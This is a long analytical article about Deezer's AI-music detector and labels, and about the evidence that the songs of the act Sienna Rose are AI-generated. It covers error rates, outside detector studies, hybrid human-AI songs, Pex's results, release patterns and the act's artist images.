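Listening to AI-generated music also grew, from about 0.5% of Deezer's streams in June and September 2025 to between 1% and 3% in 2026. Most AI-generated tracks are never played on Deezer. Deezer attributes the low share of streams to its ban on recommending these songs. The ban probably helps, but comparing the share of streams with the share of uploads exaggerates its effect, because new uploads compete with everything already on the service. Deezer's catalogue had passed 200 million items by 2023.

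Deezer cites fraud as the main reason for its rules. In June 2025, it reported that up to 70% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent. In January 2026, it raised this to up to 85% for 2025, "depending on the month", compared with 8% for the whole catalogue. The 85% is thus the figure for the worst month, but the April announcement left out that qualification. The Star instead reported that Deezer had removed up to 85% of the fraudulent AI streams, which would measure how much of the fraud Deezer caught.

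A generator makes it easy to produce thousands of songs, and a fraudster can spread fake plays across them so that no single song stands out. Lanternier told the Associated Press that fraudsters "create tons of songs" and then try to get them onto playlists or into recommendations. Excluding flagged songs from both prevents this. But AI music accounts for only a minority of the fraud on Deezer. Even if it made up 3% of all streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, fraudulent AI streams would be about 2.6% of all streams, or a third of the 8% that Deezer found to be fraudulent overall.

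Deezer concludes that fraud is the main purpose of uploading fully AI-generated tracks. Its figures on streams don't establish this, because a few people with many bots could produce most of the fake plays, while many other uploaders might simply have made songs that nobody wanted to hear.

None of the reports on Sienna Rose accuses anyone of faking plays of her songs, and Deezer's statement to TechRadar did not mention fraud. The 85% figure doesn't support such an accusation, because it covers streams of millions of different tracks on Deezer, while her audience was mainly on Spotify and included people who discussed the songs in public.

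Deezer also has a reason to label AI-generated music that is unrelated to fraud, which is that listeners can't hear the difference. In October 2025, it commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 people in eight countries. In a blind test with two AI-generated songs and one human-made song, 97% could not tell which was which. That is worse than random guessing, which would identify all three songs correctly about one time in eight, so the 97% may partly reflect how Ipsos scored the answers. The survey also found that 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, which is easier to interpret.

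### Changes after January 2026

Deezer began licensing its detector to other companies on 29 January 2026, about two weeks after Rolling Stone's article. The Star's headline called Sacem, the French agency that collects royalties for songwriters, a licensee, but Deezer wrote only that it had carried out successful tests with Sacem. Deezer also said that Billboard, the American music magazine, uses the tool to identify AI-generated songs in its charts. Licensing allowed the same kind of flag to affect a Sienna Rose song outside Deezer, though it changed nothing about the song on Deezer.

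In April, Deezer announced that it had stopped storing high-resolution versions of AI-generated tracks. High-resolution files are large and meant for listeners who want better sound. A flagged song would still play, but not in high resolution.

On 11 June, Deezer released a free online checker for playlists on other services. Users connect an account from one of 20 platforms, and Deezer scans their playlists for AI-generated tracks. Someone with "Into the Blue" in a playlist could use the checker to find out whether Deezer considered the song AI-generated, without subscribing to Deezer. The result would not change how the other service treats the song.

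On 21 July, Deezer announced a stricter policy: it would systematically remove AI-generated tracks that people had used for streaming fraud or that nobody had played for at least six months. Most AI-generated tracks on Deezer are never played, so the six-month rule could remove a large part of what Deezer has flagged. That rule would be unlikely to affect Sienna Rose's best-known songs, which must have had at least an occasional play, but it might affect an obscure album track. The fraud rule would apply only if Deezer found manipulated plays, and the announcement doesn't specify how many it would take.

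It is unclear how far Deezer has applied this rule. The notes to the July announcement still contained the older sentence about giving "careful consideration" to removing content, and Wendel repeated it in October. The sentence may be standard text that nobody updated.

The search setting that Deezer announced on 13 October would make the biggest difference to a listener who wanted to avoid Sienna Rose. Deezer promised to introduce it worldwide before the end of 2026. It is optional, so her songs would still appear for everyone who left it off. Deezer advertised the setting as a way to remove AI music completely from the "streaming experience", but the only mechanism it described was excluding that music from search results. It did not explain whether a flagged song would also disappear from a playlist that the user had already made, or how the setting would treat an artist with both flagged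 and unflagged albums. Deezer's statement to TechRadar described Sienna Rose as such an artist.

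## How much of her catalogue carried the label

Deezer told Rolling Stone that "many" of Sienna Rose's albums and songs were "detected and flagged as AI", and according to The Star it told the BBC much the same. It told TechRadar that it had tagged "the majority" of her albums. Deezer never told journalists that it had flagged all of her music, and it gave no total, percentage or list of titles in any of these statements.

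The comments to Rolling Stone and the BBC were about flags, while the comment to TechRadar was about albums with a visible label, so "the majority" does not indicate how many songs Deezer had flagged.

Several articles claimed more than Deezer did. TechRadar wrote that Deezer had flagged "all of her content" and had called her music completely AI-generated. Neither claim is in the statement TechRadar printed, where "fully AI-generated" appears only in a description of Deezer's rule on recommendations. LaineyGossip, a celebrity news site, also wrote "all of her content", directly above Deezer's own word, "majority". AI Musicpreneur, a site about AI in the music business, wrote in a heading that Deezer had flagged her "Entire Catalog", but then quoted Deezer as saying "many".

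A majority of albums could mean very different numbers of songs. iMusician counted three EPs, which are short albums, and one full-length album. These are probably the four releases on Geo News's list, which have six, eight, nine and ten tracks. A majority would be at least three releases. Deezer labels an album if it detects even one AI-generated track, so three labelled releases could contain between three and 27 flagged tracks, out of 33 across all four. Three would hardly be "many" songs, but 12 or 27 might be.

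Deezer may have been counting a larger catalogue. Sienna Rose had only one album in the strict sense by iMusician's count, so "many albums" must include EPs, older uploads or both. If Deezer carried all ten albums that Consequence reported, a majority would be at least six.

### What reporters saw on Deezer

On 14 January, the day Rolling Stone published Deezer's confirmation, Stereogum looked for the label and found it on only one album, *Honey On The Moon*. The notice read, "This album includes tracks detected as AI-generated." This is more definite than the 2025 wording, in which some tracks "may have been created" with AI, but neither version identifies the tracks.

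Stereogum saw the label on one album, which is hard to reconcile with "many" flagged albums if every flag produces a label immediately. A display fault is unlikely to explain the difference, because the version of Deezer that Stereogum used could show the label. Even the desktop app had started to show it by mid-September 2025, according to a Mac user in the forum thread *Deezer just rolled out the world's first AI music tagging system*.

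The label was also least informative on *Honey On The Moon*, because that album features a second act, Let Babylon Burn. Deezer would have displayed the label even if the only track it detected was by Let Babylon Burn. Someone who saw the label that day without knowing about Deezer's statement to Rolling Stone could not have concluded that any song by Sienna Rose alone was AI-generated.

Stereogum called Let Babylon Burn "definitely AI-generated", but the biography it quoted is less clear. The biography mentions "self-written lyrics", acoustic music and recording alongside "AI-enhanced creativity", which could describe a person who gets some help from AI or one who feeds lyrics into a generator. This makes it more plausible that the act's tracks triggered the label, but doesn't show that they did.

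Headphonesty later gave a different account, writing in a caption that all of Sienna Rose's albums "are now flagged as AI on Deezer". An outside reporter could see labels but not flags, so the caption presumably means that every album page carried the label.

It is unclear whether the reports progressed from one labelled album to a majority and then to all of them, because neither TechRadar's article nor Headphonesty's has a clear date. Both use the BBC's count of 45 tracks, so they probably appeared after 17 January. Headphonesty gives Sienna Rose 2.7 million monthly listeners and TechRadar gives 3.6 million, which suggests that Headphonesty may have looked first. If so, Deezer said "the majority" after a reporter had seen the label on everything. Both could still be right if Headphonesty looked at the main albums on her artist page while Deezer counted every release under her name.

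### The leaked study of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, the Guardian reported on a leaked study of how Deezer, Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube and Tidal label AI-generated music. The study came from one of the three major record companies (Universal, Sony and Warner), but the newspaper did not say which. Two articles from that day describe the findings, one by Houghton and the other a summary by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

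The study found AI-generated tracks with millions of plays and no label. It also found that a release could carry a label on one service and not on another. Houghton names Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, another AI act, as examples. Anadolu Ajansı writes that songs by both lacked a label on "some platforms".

Neither article shows that any Sienna Rose track lacked a label on Deezer. Houghton includes Deezer among the services that were streaming AI-generated tracks without disclosure, so Deezer had missed some music, but all of it may have been by other acts. The finding about Sienna Rose would hold even if Deezer had labelled all her albums and another service had labelled none.

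The study rated Deezer the most consistent labeller of the five. Neither article gives the scores or explains how the record company decided which tracks were AI-generated. Deezer's labels are public and the press had reported them widely, so if the researchers used those labels to choose acts for the study, Deezer would have had an advantage. The rating would mean more if they ran their own detector.

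It is also unclear what the study counted as a label. In November 2025, a forum user who opened Enlly Blue's album *Softly Floating* in Deezer's iPhone app saw the notice on the album page but not on the songs, so anyone who heard one of them in a playlist would not have seen it. A study could have counted these songs as labelled or unlabelled, depending on whether it checked album pages or individual tracks.

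Deezer's reply suggests that at least some of the gaps were detection failures. According to Houghton, the company said that its software can miss AI-generated tracks if uploaders use special tools to remove the traces, and that a future update would probably catch the cases the Guardian had raised. YouTube added labels to the tracks the newspaper pointed out, whereas Deezer apparently preferred to wait until its software could detect them. Waiting would keep Deezer's labels tied to what the software measures, but leave known cases unlabelled in the meantime.

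### Possible reasons for the gaps

The best-supported explanation for January is that Deezer flagged albums some time before labelling them. Deezer confirmed that it had flagged many albums on the same day that Stereogum found only one label, so the other flagged albums must not have been labelled yet. Headphonesty's use of the word "now" also suggests that something had changed.

An ordinary queue doesn't explain the delay, though, because it would have reached the releases from September, October and November before *Honey On The Moon*, which came out in December. Deezer could also label music quickly. On 28 June 2025, eight days after the label was introduced, a forum user saw it on a new release by The Velvet Sundown, a rock act that Michigan Public (2025) describes as a "synthetic music project" with two albums in quick succession. Perhaps Deezer reviewed the rest of Sienna Rose's albums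 once journalists started asking about her, but it has not said so.

Her first single may predate Deezer's detector, which might explain why Deezer said "the majority" and not "all", although Deezer appears to flag older tracks as well. The older albums that Consequence found on Tidal are less likely to explain that wording. Consequence dates the earliest version of Sienna Rose to September 2025, when the detector was already in use, so Deezer should have scanned those albums on delivery, if it received them at all.

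A song can also appear more than once, as a single and then on an album, or again after the uploader deletes and resubmits it. The detector should give the same result for identical audio, but Deezer attaches the label to a release, so listeners could see it on one copy but not on another. The forum user who checked Enlly Blue found no notice on the page for the single "Through My Soul" and thought that Deezer did not label singles.

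Deezer probably did not have a general exemption for singles, at least by late 2026. Wendel reported over 14 million labelled albums alongside the 42 million flagged tracks, or about three flagged tracks per labelled album. That ratio would be very low if the 14 million were mostly full-length albums of generated songs, so Deezer is probably counting singles as albums and labelling many of them. None of the reports documents a resubmitted Sienna Rose song, although the differing counts of her tracks are compatible with one.

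Random detector errors cannot explain whole albums without a label. Deezer estimates that it misses about two in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks. If misses were independent, it would have about a 9% chance of missing at least one of 45 generated tracks. But an album goes unlabelled only if Deezer misses every track on it, and for a six-track EP the chance of that would be practically zero. Misses would not actually be independent, because tracks on the same album have often gone through the same software. An unlabelled album of generated songs would therefore point to a shared cause, such as an unfamiliar generator or a tool that removes traces of AI generation.

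Deezer has offered altered audio as an explanation, but only for the cases in December, and it is not known to have mentioned Sienna Rose. This explanation fits her older songs poorly. Deezer had detected many of them by January, so the files it held then still contained the traces. The uploader would have had to alter the recordings and deliver them again to escape detection later. Altered audio is more plausible for any new songs, or for songs that Deezer had never flagged.

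The remaining possibility is that some tracks were not fully AI-generated. A song with a real singer and band could properly go without a label, but a human contribution does not always prevent one. One songwriter in the forum thread had a generator make a cover version of an existing song with vocals, then edited the result and added a human harmony, and Deezer still labelled it. Another user, who wrote lyrics and used a generator for the music, complained that Deezer had flagged "some of the songs", which suggests that it had not flagged others made in a similar way. So even if Deezer left some of Sienna Rose's songs unflagged, they may have been made the same way as the rest.

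Deezer's free playlist checker, *How much AI music is there in your playlists?*, now shows results for individual tracks. Anyone could put all of Sienna Rose's available songs into a playlist and see which ones Deezer detects as AI-generated. The results would reflect the current version of the detector, so they would not show which songs Deezer had flagged in January, and they would not cover albums the uploader has since removed.

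## How far a flag can be trusted

Deezer's detector can wrongly flag a song that people sang and played (a false positive) or miss a song that a generator made. Frequent false positives would be a reason to doubt the flags on Sienna Rose's albums, while frequent misses would only make the absence of a flag on her other tracks less informative. Most published criticism of detectors is about misses.

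### The error rates Deezer gives

Deezer's *Detect AI music*, a sales page for business customers, repeats the false positive rate of under one in 10,000. Deezer also advertises an accuracy of 99.8%, which seems to be the share of generated tracks that it catches, because Deezer explains the number by its estimate of two misses per 1,000 generated tracks. Accuracy would normally mean the share of all tracks, human-made and generated, that a detector gets right.

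The number is easy to confuse with the 99.8% that Afchar and colleagues reported in January 2025 for a different program. They added that "getting a good test score is not the end of the story".

Deezer measured the rates itself. Moussallam, its head of research, said the 99.8% figure came from the company's own tests, according to TechRadar's *Deezer just gave Spotify a great opportunity*. Deezer's sales page doesn't name the test music or an outside tester.

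To support a false positive rate below one in 10,000, a tester would need to run the detector on about 30,000 human-made tracks without a single false positive. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb that if a detector makes no mistakes on *n* human-made tracks, its highest plausible false positive rate is about 3/*n*. The largest human-made collection in the independent tests had about 20,000 tracks.

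Deezer's catalogue has more than enough music from before generated songs for such a test. But these recordings are easier to classify, because their producers had few AI tools to use. The rate of false flags could be higher for a soul record made in 2025, and it is much harder to measure because nobody has a reliable list of which new uploads are human-made.

Deezer received roughly 94,000 unflagged tracks a day in January 2026. At that volume, even the advertised rate of one error per 10,000 would mean about nine human-made tracks wrongly flagged each day, or 3,400 a year.

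### The chance that a flagged track is generated

How often a flag is right also depends on how much of the incoming music is generated. If *p* is that share, *c* is the share of generated tracks the detector catches and *f* is the share of human-made tracks it wrongly flags, then:

chance that a flagged track is generated = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Deezer put *p* at 34% in November 2025, while Sienna Rose's albums were coming out. At that share, 34,000 of the 100,000 uploads in the table would be AI-generated and 66,000 human-made.

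| Rates used | Generated tracks caught | Human-made tracks flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Chance a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's own | 99.8% | 0.01% | 33,932 | 7 | 99.98% |
| Cautious assumption | 99% | 0.5% | 33,660 | 330 | 99.0% |
| Pessimistic assumption | 99% | 5.6% | 33,660 | 3,696 | 90.1% |

Even with 50 times as many false positives as Deezer reports, as in the cautious row, a flag would be right 99% of the time. The 5.6% false-positive rate in the last row comes from an outside test of the published method on unfamiliar music. At that rate, some of Deezer's 34% would be mistakes, because the 34% is a count of flags, and the chance that a flag is right would be closer to 89%.

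The result holds for an average upload in late 2025. In a collection where only 1% of the tracks were AI-generated, the cautious rates would produce 990 correct flags and 495 wrong ones per 100,000 tracks, so a third of the flags would be mistakes. In a collection of recordings from 2005, every flag would be a mistake. Music from an anonymous act with several releases in a few months is presumably more likely than the average upload to be AI-generated, but that judgement doesn't come from the detector.

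### Dozens of flags from one source

Each flagged Sienna Rose song counts as fully separate evidence only if false positives occur independently from song to song. If they did, at the cautious rate of 0.5%, the chance of wrongly flagging two given human-made songs would be one in 40,000, and for five songs it would be about one in 320 billion. Wrongly flagging dozens of songs would be even less likely.

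The multiplication is valid only if the detector's mistakes are independent, but songs by one act usually share a studio, a producer and software. Suppose the producer ran every finished song through a program containing a neural decoder. The decoder would leave peaks in all of them, and the detector could wrongly flag the whole catalogue because of those peaks.

Some ordinary studio software contains the same kind of layer that causes the peaks in generators, so it could cause false positives. One example is Demucs, a program that splits a finished recording into voice and instruments. In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, a paper from Deezer's research department, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) expected Demucs to leave artefacts of its own. In the one song they examined closely, however, the detector's score fell to zero wherever the generated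 voice stopped, even on the parts that Demucs had separated. Demucs did not cause a false positive there, though other programs might.

Extra flags add limited evidence if a single cause could make the detector wrong about all of an act's songs. Suppose that one human-made act in 1,000 uses software that misleads the detector on every song, and that the detector otherwise makes no mistakes. With 34% of music generated, the odds that a flagged act is generated are about 515 to 1, whether Deezer has flagged one song or 45. Extra flags do help rule out an accidental error on a single track, but that is a smaller worry.

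A second detector adds more evidence if it looks for something different. In *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring*, López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues (2026) needed a set of songs that were almost certainly generated, so they accepted a song only if five detectors flagged it as AI-generated. They set the thresholds so that none of the five flagged any of 5,000 older human-made tracks. However, four of the five followed designs by Deezer's researchers, and two of those four used identical measurements of the audio. Agreement among these five is stronger evidence than a flag from one detector, but much weaker than agreement among five unrelated tests.

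### False positives in outside tests

The most relevant outside test is MUSEBENCH, a comparison of detectors by Liu and colleagues that includes Deezer's published method but not its production system. They trained nine detectors on part of a collection of 361,166 tracks, which includes music from ten generators, and used two commercial detectors unchanged. They generally judged each track from a ten-second excerpt.

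On music like that in the training set, Deezer's method scored 97.6%, averaged across human-made and generated tracks. Several large neural networks did better, at 99.5% to 99.8%. But Deezer's method did best when Liu and colleagues tested the detectors on 8,672 human-made tracks from a different source, the Free Music Archive, all uploaded before 2010. It correctly passed 94.4% of them. The next best detector passed 79.8%, and most of the others passed less than 60%, so networks with nearly perfect scores on the first test wrongly flagged a large part of this collection.

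This is good evidence for looking at peaks instead of training a large network on whole songs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method may lean towards labelling music as human-made, which would explain part of the result. It missed a lot of music from several generators that they had left out of its training.

A 5.6% false positive rate is still 560 times the limit Deezer advertises. Differences in training probably explain some of the gap. When Rigaud and colleagues trained the same method on other tracks from the Free Music Archive, it wrongly flagged only 0.025% of ten-second human-made excerpts and no complete tracks. Their task was easier because the generated class came from a single codec, but a difference of more than 200 times on music from one archive still suggests that the rate depends heavily on the detector's training data. Deezer's production system was built on 94 million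 songs, which should help it here and makes the advertised rate more believable than the 5.6% alone would suggest.

The commercial detectors in MUSEBENCH vary widely in reliability. Resemble AI, known mainly for detecting fake speech, wrongly flagged 70.8% of the human-made tracks it received. The French company Ircam Amplify rarely flagged human music but missed 28.9% of the generated tracks. Neither result applies to Deezer, but a news report that "an AI detector" flagged a song means very little unless it names the detector.

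Release dates offer another check. López-Ayala and colleagues plotted their five detectors' scores for songs released from 2021 to 2026 by the artists with the most suspected AI tracks. The scores stayed low until the release of Suno v3.5 in the summer of 2024, then rose sharply. If the detectors had been responding to some feature of modern production, they should also have flagged many songs from 2021 to 2023. The scores later declined, which the researchers attribute to newer versions of Suno that the detectors had not been trained to recognise.

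An uploader has confirmed at least one flag from Deezer's production system. The Velvet Sundown, which had Deezer's AI label in June 2025, later acknowledged in its Spotify biography that AI had composed and voiced all its music, GBH reported. One confirmed case can't establish an error rate, but it shows that the system worked on a disputed act that people were listening to.

### What detectors miss

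The first large independent study appeared in June 2025. According to the summary of *The AI music arms race*, Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues (2025) collected about 1,770 hours of full tracks, with 10,000 human-made songs from a research collection and 20,000 tracks from generators. They found that simple audio processing easily fooled the commercial detector they tested, which was Ircam Amplify's, not Deezer's. Dugelay and colleagues, describing the same study, add that simple statistical classifiers could match or beat SpecTTTra, a large network also used in Deezer's tests, and that all the detectors failed badly on altered audio.

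Cros Vila and colleagues also criticised how researchers design such tests. If the generated and human-made tracks come in different file formats, a detector can score well by recognising the format, but its score will drop sharply elsewhere.

Generated music is even harder to detect on television. In *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring*, López-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues (2026) took 476 pieces of human-made production music and had Suno v3.5 continue each one, giving every piece a generated counterpart in the same style. They mixed the human and generated music with speech, following the timing and loudness of real broadcasts, to make 3,294 one-minute excerpts. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of generated music the detector finds, up to a perfect score of 100%.

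A small neural network that scored 99.97% on clean music fell to 27.6% on these excerpts. The best version of SpecTTTra reached 61.1%. Even speech so quiet that a listener would barely notice it lowered every detector's score by about 10%.

The August follow-up found worse results on real television. The researchers gathered 40 hours of clips from an archive covering more than 4,200 channels, half with generated music and half with human-made. A network trained on clean songs scored 0.992 out of 1 on clean music and 0.186 on the broadcasts. Adding speech to the training material raised the broadcast score only to 0.472. The archive stores sound only up to 4 kHz, so it lacks the 5 to 16 kHz range in which Deezer's published detector normally searches for peaks.

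These failures matter little for the flags on Sienna Rose's albums, because Deezer receives complete songs with nobody talking over them. They would matter to someone trying to identify "Into the Blue" while a television presenter talks over it. They also make a clean result less reliable when it comes from a short clip recorded off a phone or a video.

### Altered audio and the reply from Deezer's researchers

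People can alter a file to try to hide that its music was generated. Deezer acknowledged in the document that GBH described that people could get around its tool. In MUSEBENCH, Deezer's published method missed between about 5% and 93.6% of the generated tracks, depending on the type of alteration.

Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, replied directly to this criticism in a July 2026 paper. They collected 5,000 songs from Suno v5 and 5,000 human-made ones and kept the first 30 seconds of each. The older detector gives each frequency its own weight, so it fails when the peaks move to different frequencies. The new one compares the whole pattern of peaks with a learned template and finds the best match.

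The old and new methods both had an F1 score of 0.998 on unaltered songs. On songs with the alteration the new method was designed to handle, the old method scored 0.675 and the new one 0.986 after both had trained on altered examples. Without those examples in training, the old method scored almost zero and the new one 0.732. The new method also estimates how much someone has changed the file, which would give a person reviewing a disputed flag something concrete to check.

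The repair is partial because Dugelay and colleagues designed it for one kind of alteration. When they tried a related kind, the F1 score for Suno v5 dropped to 0.279. Nearly all of that loss came from missed AI-generated tracks, since 98.7% of the flags were still correct. They did not test several other common alterations.

Training a detector to recognize altered audio may increase its false positives. If the test songs were half human-made, like the full collection, the published scores imply that the new method wrongly flagged about 0.1% of unaltered human tracks after training on clean audio and about 0.5% after training on altered audio. A detector that accepts more variations of a pattern is more likely to find one by chance. Deezer hasn't said whether its production system uses this method, but if the company updates its software to catch disguised songs, its advertised false positive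 rate will need measuring again.

Deezer acts on flags automatically. Dugelay and colleagues recommend that a person review the evidence before a platform acts on it, and they write that false positives can do "irreparable financial and reputational harm" to musicians.

### A human singer over generated instruments

The tests so far mostly divide music into human-made and generated, but many songs combine both. A singer can record a real vocal over instruments from Suno, or a band can add a generated voice. For Sienna Rose, this is probably the flag's most important weakness, because a real woman singing over generated instruments would be a very different case from a singer who doesn't exist.

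Rigaud and colleagues tested how Deezer's published method handles such mixtures. They took 150 songs with separate stems and grouped each song's stems into a voice and an accompaniment. To imitate AI generation, they passed one part, both or neither through the codec Encodec, then mixed the parts again at five different volumes. The detector had been trained only on fully human-made and fully reconstructed songs, and it classified both types perfectly in this collection. The table gives the share of mixed songs that it flagged as fully generated.

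| Volume of the AI part, compared with the original mix | AI voice, human accompaniment | Human voice, AI accompaniment |
|---|---|---|
| 12 dB quieter | 12% | 97% |
| 6 dB quieter | 31% | 99% |
| Unchanged | 55% | 99% |
| 6 dB louder | 79% | 99% |
| 12 dB louder | 89% | 100% |

A song with a real singer over an AI accompaniment was therefore almost certain to get the same result as a fully generated one. Rigaud and colleagues think this is because drums and cymbals dominate the high frequencies the detector analyzes, while a voice is weaker there and isn't always present. The imbalance could be smaller in Sienna Rose's ballads, which have gentle rhythms and soft guitar, but nobody appears to have measured it.

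These results do not fit well with Deezer's statement that it does not typically tag AI-assisted songs. The statement may hold for songs that use only a little AI. TechRadar found no AI label on "Artificial Angels", a 2025 song by the Canadian musician Grimes with AI vocals at the beginning and end, which a detector that averages over the whole track could easily miss. But if the production system behaves like the published one, it would flag a human vocal over a fully generated backing. A flag on a Sienna Rose song is therefore weak evidence about whether the singer is human.

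Rigaud and colleagues used Demucs to separate the voice from the instruments and tested each one, but this failed because the separation spread the AI traces into both parts. When a real voice had an AI accompaniment, the method wrongly classified the voice as AI-generated 94.7% of the time. They then built a detector that combines the result for the whole mix with an estimate of how loud each part is from moment to moment. This reduced the error to 26.2%, which would still mislabel about one real singer in four. The true figure may be higher, because Demucs had trained on the same collection of songs.

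In *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026), Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues in Barcelona reached a compatible result by a different method. They replaced the stems of 240 professionally produced songs with codec reconstructions in every possible combination, producing 21,212 mixes. They measured the AI content of each mix as the share of its sound energy that came from reconstructed stems.

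The researchers' yes-or-no detector, a neural network, tended to underestimate partial AI content. When reconstructed stems supplied 40% to 50% of the energy, its typical score was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Above 90%, the score was about 0.97. It recognised drums and guitar well, the voice only partly, and the bass hardly at all. A second network, which they trained to estimate the percentage directly, was off by 7.6 percentage points on average.

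Both studies suggest that a flag means software probably produced much of the sound, especially the parts with a lot of high frequencies. Neither study used stems from a commercial generator or applied the usual finishing steps of a professional mix, so the exact percentages may not apply to Suno. The studies also leave open how a detector should label a song that combines human and AI work. MUSEBENCH includes human compositions that a generator remixed following advice from professional musicians, and Liu and colleagues count it as an error when a detector labels one as human. By that standard, Deezer's method missed 36.8% of them. A service that wanted to label only fully generated music might consider the same results correct, which is why Cros Vila and colleagues questioned the definition of "AI music".

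### Lyrics, people and deception

Deezer's flag doesn't show whether a person wrote the lyrics or melody of a song. "We don't know if you wrote the lyrics for yourself", Moussallam told TechRadar. Someone could have spent months writing "Into the Blue" on a piano before giving it to a generator, and Deezer would flag it the same way as a song made from a one-line prompt.

A flag also cannot show who owns the account. Deezer's software would give the same result for a file whether a solo songwriter, a record company or a person running hundreds of invented artists uploaded it.

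Whether anyone was deceived depends on what the uploader told listeners and what they believed. When the Velvet Sundown admitted using AI, the public learned something new about the same recordings. For Sienna Rose, the evidence about what listeners were told is in the biography, the videos and the record companies' descriptions.

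## Evidence from outside Deezer

On 29 January 2026, about two weeks after Deezer first confirmed its flags, Pex published results from a second detector. Pex helps rights holders find copies of their music online and had recently launched a product that detects AI-generated songs. *Our AI Song Detector confirms Sienna Rose is AI-generated music* (Handy, 2026) reports that the product classified all five Sienna Rose songs it tested as "Made by AI" and named Suno as the likely generator of each.

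Pex tested "Into the Blue", "Where Your Warmth Begins", "Breathe Again", "Hold Me Where I Mend" and "Falling Slow". Deezer named no songs in its statements, so these appear to be the first published results for individual recordings. They cover two of Rose's three songs in the Viral 50, including the one from Selena Gomez's post.

Handy does not explain how Pex chose the songs. Even if Pex chose them at random, some of Rose's other songs could be human-made. If 45% of her songs were human-made, five songs picked at random would all be AI-generated about one time in 20.

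The post is also an advertisement. In it, Pex calls its detector "industry-leading", gives no scores or error rates, and ends by inviting readers to get in touch. Pex might not have published a mixed result, since it would have made a poor advertisement. But exaggerating would have been risky, because anyone can run the same songs through another detector.

A possible overlap between Pex's and Deezer's methods is a bigger concern than dishonesty. Pex's detector identifies the generator as well as flagging the song, so it may rely on artefacts similar to those Deezer uses, and the same studio software could then cause false positives in both. The earlier assumption that one human-made act in 1,000 uses software that triggers Deezer's detector on every song gave odds of about 515 to 1 that a flagged act is generated. If half of those acts would also trigger Pex's detector, its result doubles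 the odds to about 1,030 to 1. If only one in 20 would, the odds rise to about 10,300 to 1. Pex has not published enough about its method to show which share is closer to the truth.

The Suno prediction adds little evidence by itself. Handy describes Suno as the most popular generator, so a detector that has to select one will often select Suno. If Deezer had also identified Suno as the source of her songs, it would have been harder to attribute both results to ordinary studio software. Pex also gave one result per song, which does not show whether a person sang over generated instruments.

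### The release record

The BBC counted at least 45 Sienna Rose tracks from 28 September to 5 December 2025, or about 4.6 a week. It thought even Prince, who was famous for his output, would have struggled to match that pace, according to a reprint by Fiji's FBC News, *The mysterious singer with millions of streams* (2026).

Consequence counted ten Sienna Rose albums between September and December, or about one every 12 days. The Velvet Sundown, which has admitted using AI, released albums at about the same pace, with three in just over a month, according to iMusician.

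Release dates don't show when anyone recorded the songs, though. If Sienna Rose began with the single that some reports date to February 2024, she had 95 weeks before 5 December 2025 to record 45 tracks, or about one every two weeks. A hard-working singer with a home studio could manage that. It would still be odd to release them so quickly, since a new album every 12 days gives listeners little time to find the previous one. Someone using a generator has less reason to wait. The BBC noted that launching an act like this costs practically nothing, so the uploader can put out dozens of songs and see which ones people like.

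The release record is weaker evidence than the audio tests, but it is useful because a studio program that caused false positives in two detectors would not make a singer release albums faster.

iMusician also thought it likely that bots had supplied some of the early plays. It gave no evidence for this, and fake plays would reveal nothing about how someone made the songs.

### The singer in the pictures

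According to Consequence, the woman in Sienna Rose's pictures changed twice within a few months. In September 2025, the pictures showed a pale redhead, whose albums later disappeared from Spotify but stayed on Tidal. They soon showed a brunette, and by the time the songs went viral, they showed a Black woman singing R&B.

These pictures appear to show different women, not one singer who dyed her hair. If one uploader released all of the albums, at least some of the pictures do not show whoever is singing. Removing the early albums would have kept new listeners from noticing the change.

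A more innocent but seemingly unlikely explanation, which Consequence did not discuss, is that the albums are by unrelated artists who share the fairly ordinary name Sienna Rose. Streaming services sometimes put albums by artists with the same name on one page, and Spotify could have moved the redhead's albums to correct this while Tidal left them where they were. However, two or three artists called Sienna Rose would have to have started releasing albums within a few months of each other. The credits on the Tidal albums could help settle the matter if they list the same record company or distributor as "Into the Blue".

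The later portraits also looked artificial to several people. The BBC described the headshots on her Instagram account as "strangely homogenous", with the gauzy lighting typical of AI image generators. iMusician noticed that her appearance varied between photos and cover art. These observations are compatible, because an image generator can repeat a style of lighting more easily than a face. Generated portraits don't imply generated music, however, since a real singer who wanted to stay anonymous might use them.

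The lack of public appearances has become stronger evidence over time. In January, the BBC found no concerts or videos, and iMusician found no cover versions on YouTube, where an unknown singer might have posted some. That was only mildly suspicious, because hardly anyone had been looking for her a few weeks earlier. By September, she had been famous for eight months, and RouteNote still knew of no verified singer. An artist with millions of listeners would normally have given interviews or played paid concerts by then.

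### What listeners heard

Besides the hiss, the BBC pointed to uneven drumming, bland lyrics and singing that sticks closely to the tune and stays restrained even in the last chorus. All of these have ordinary explanations. Human drummers can be uneven, many people write bland lyrics, and restrained singing is part of the appeal of Norah Jones, one of the singers the BBC compared Sienna Rose to. The drumming would be the easiest to check, because anyone can measure the timing of the beats, but none of the reports mentions a measurement.

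Some of the listeners the BBC quoted also judged more than the sound. The TikTok music critic Elosi57 liked the music but found it "very 'uncanny valley'", and decided it was AI after looking at the artist's profile. The broadcaster Gemma Cairney said the photographs looked a little unreal before asking whether the songs lacked soul. A Bluesky user who thought the music "isn't BAD" agreed with someone else that it sounds soulless once you know it is AI.

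In Deezer's own survey from October 2025, 97% of participants could not tell generated music from human-made music, which seems to suggest that such judgements are worthless. According to Wendel, Ipsos ran the survey online over five days with adults aged 18 to 65 in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, and used quotas to make each national sample representative. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reported that the three tracks in the blind test were samples of rock music. Two came from a generator and the third from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

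The technology journalist Terrence O'Brien explained in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that participants failed unless they classified all three tracks correctly. Someone who got two right therefore counted as unable to tell the difference.

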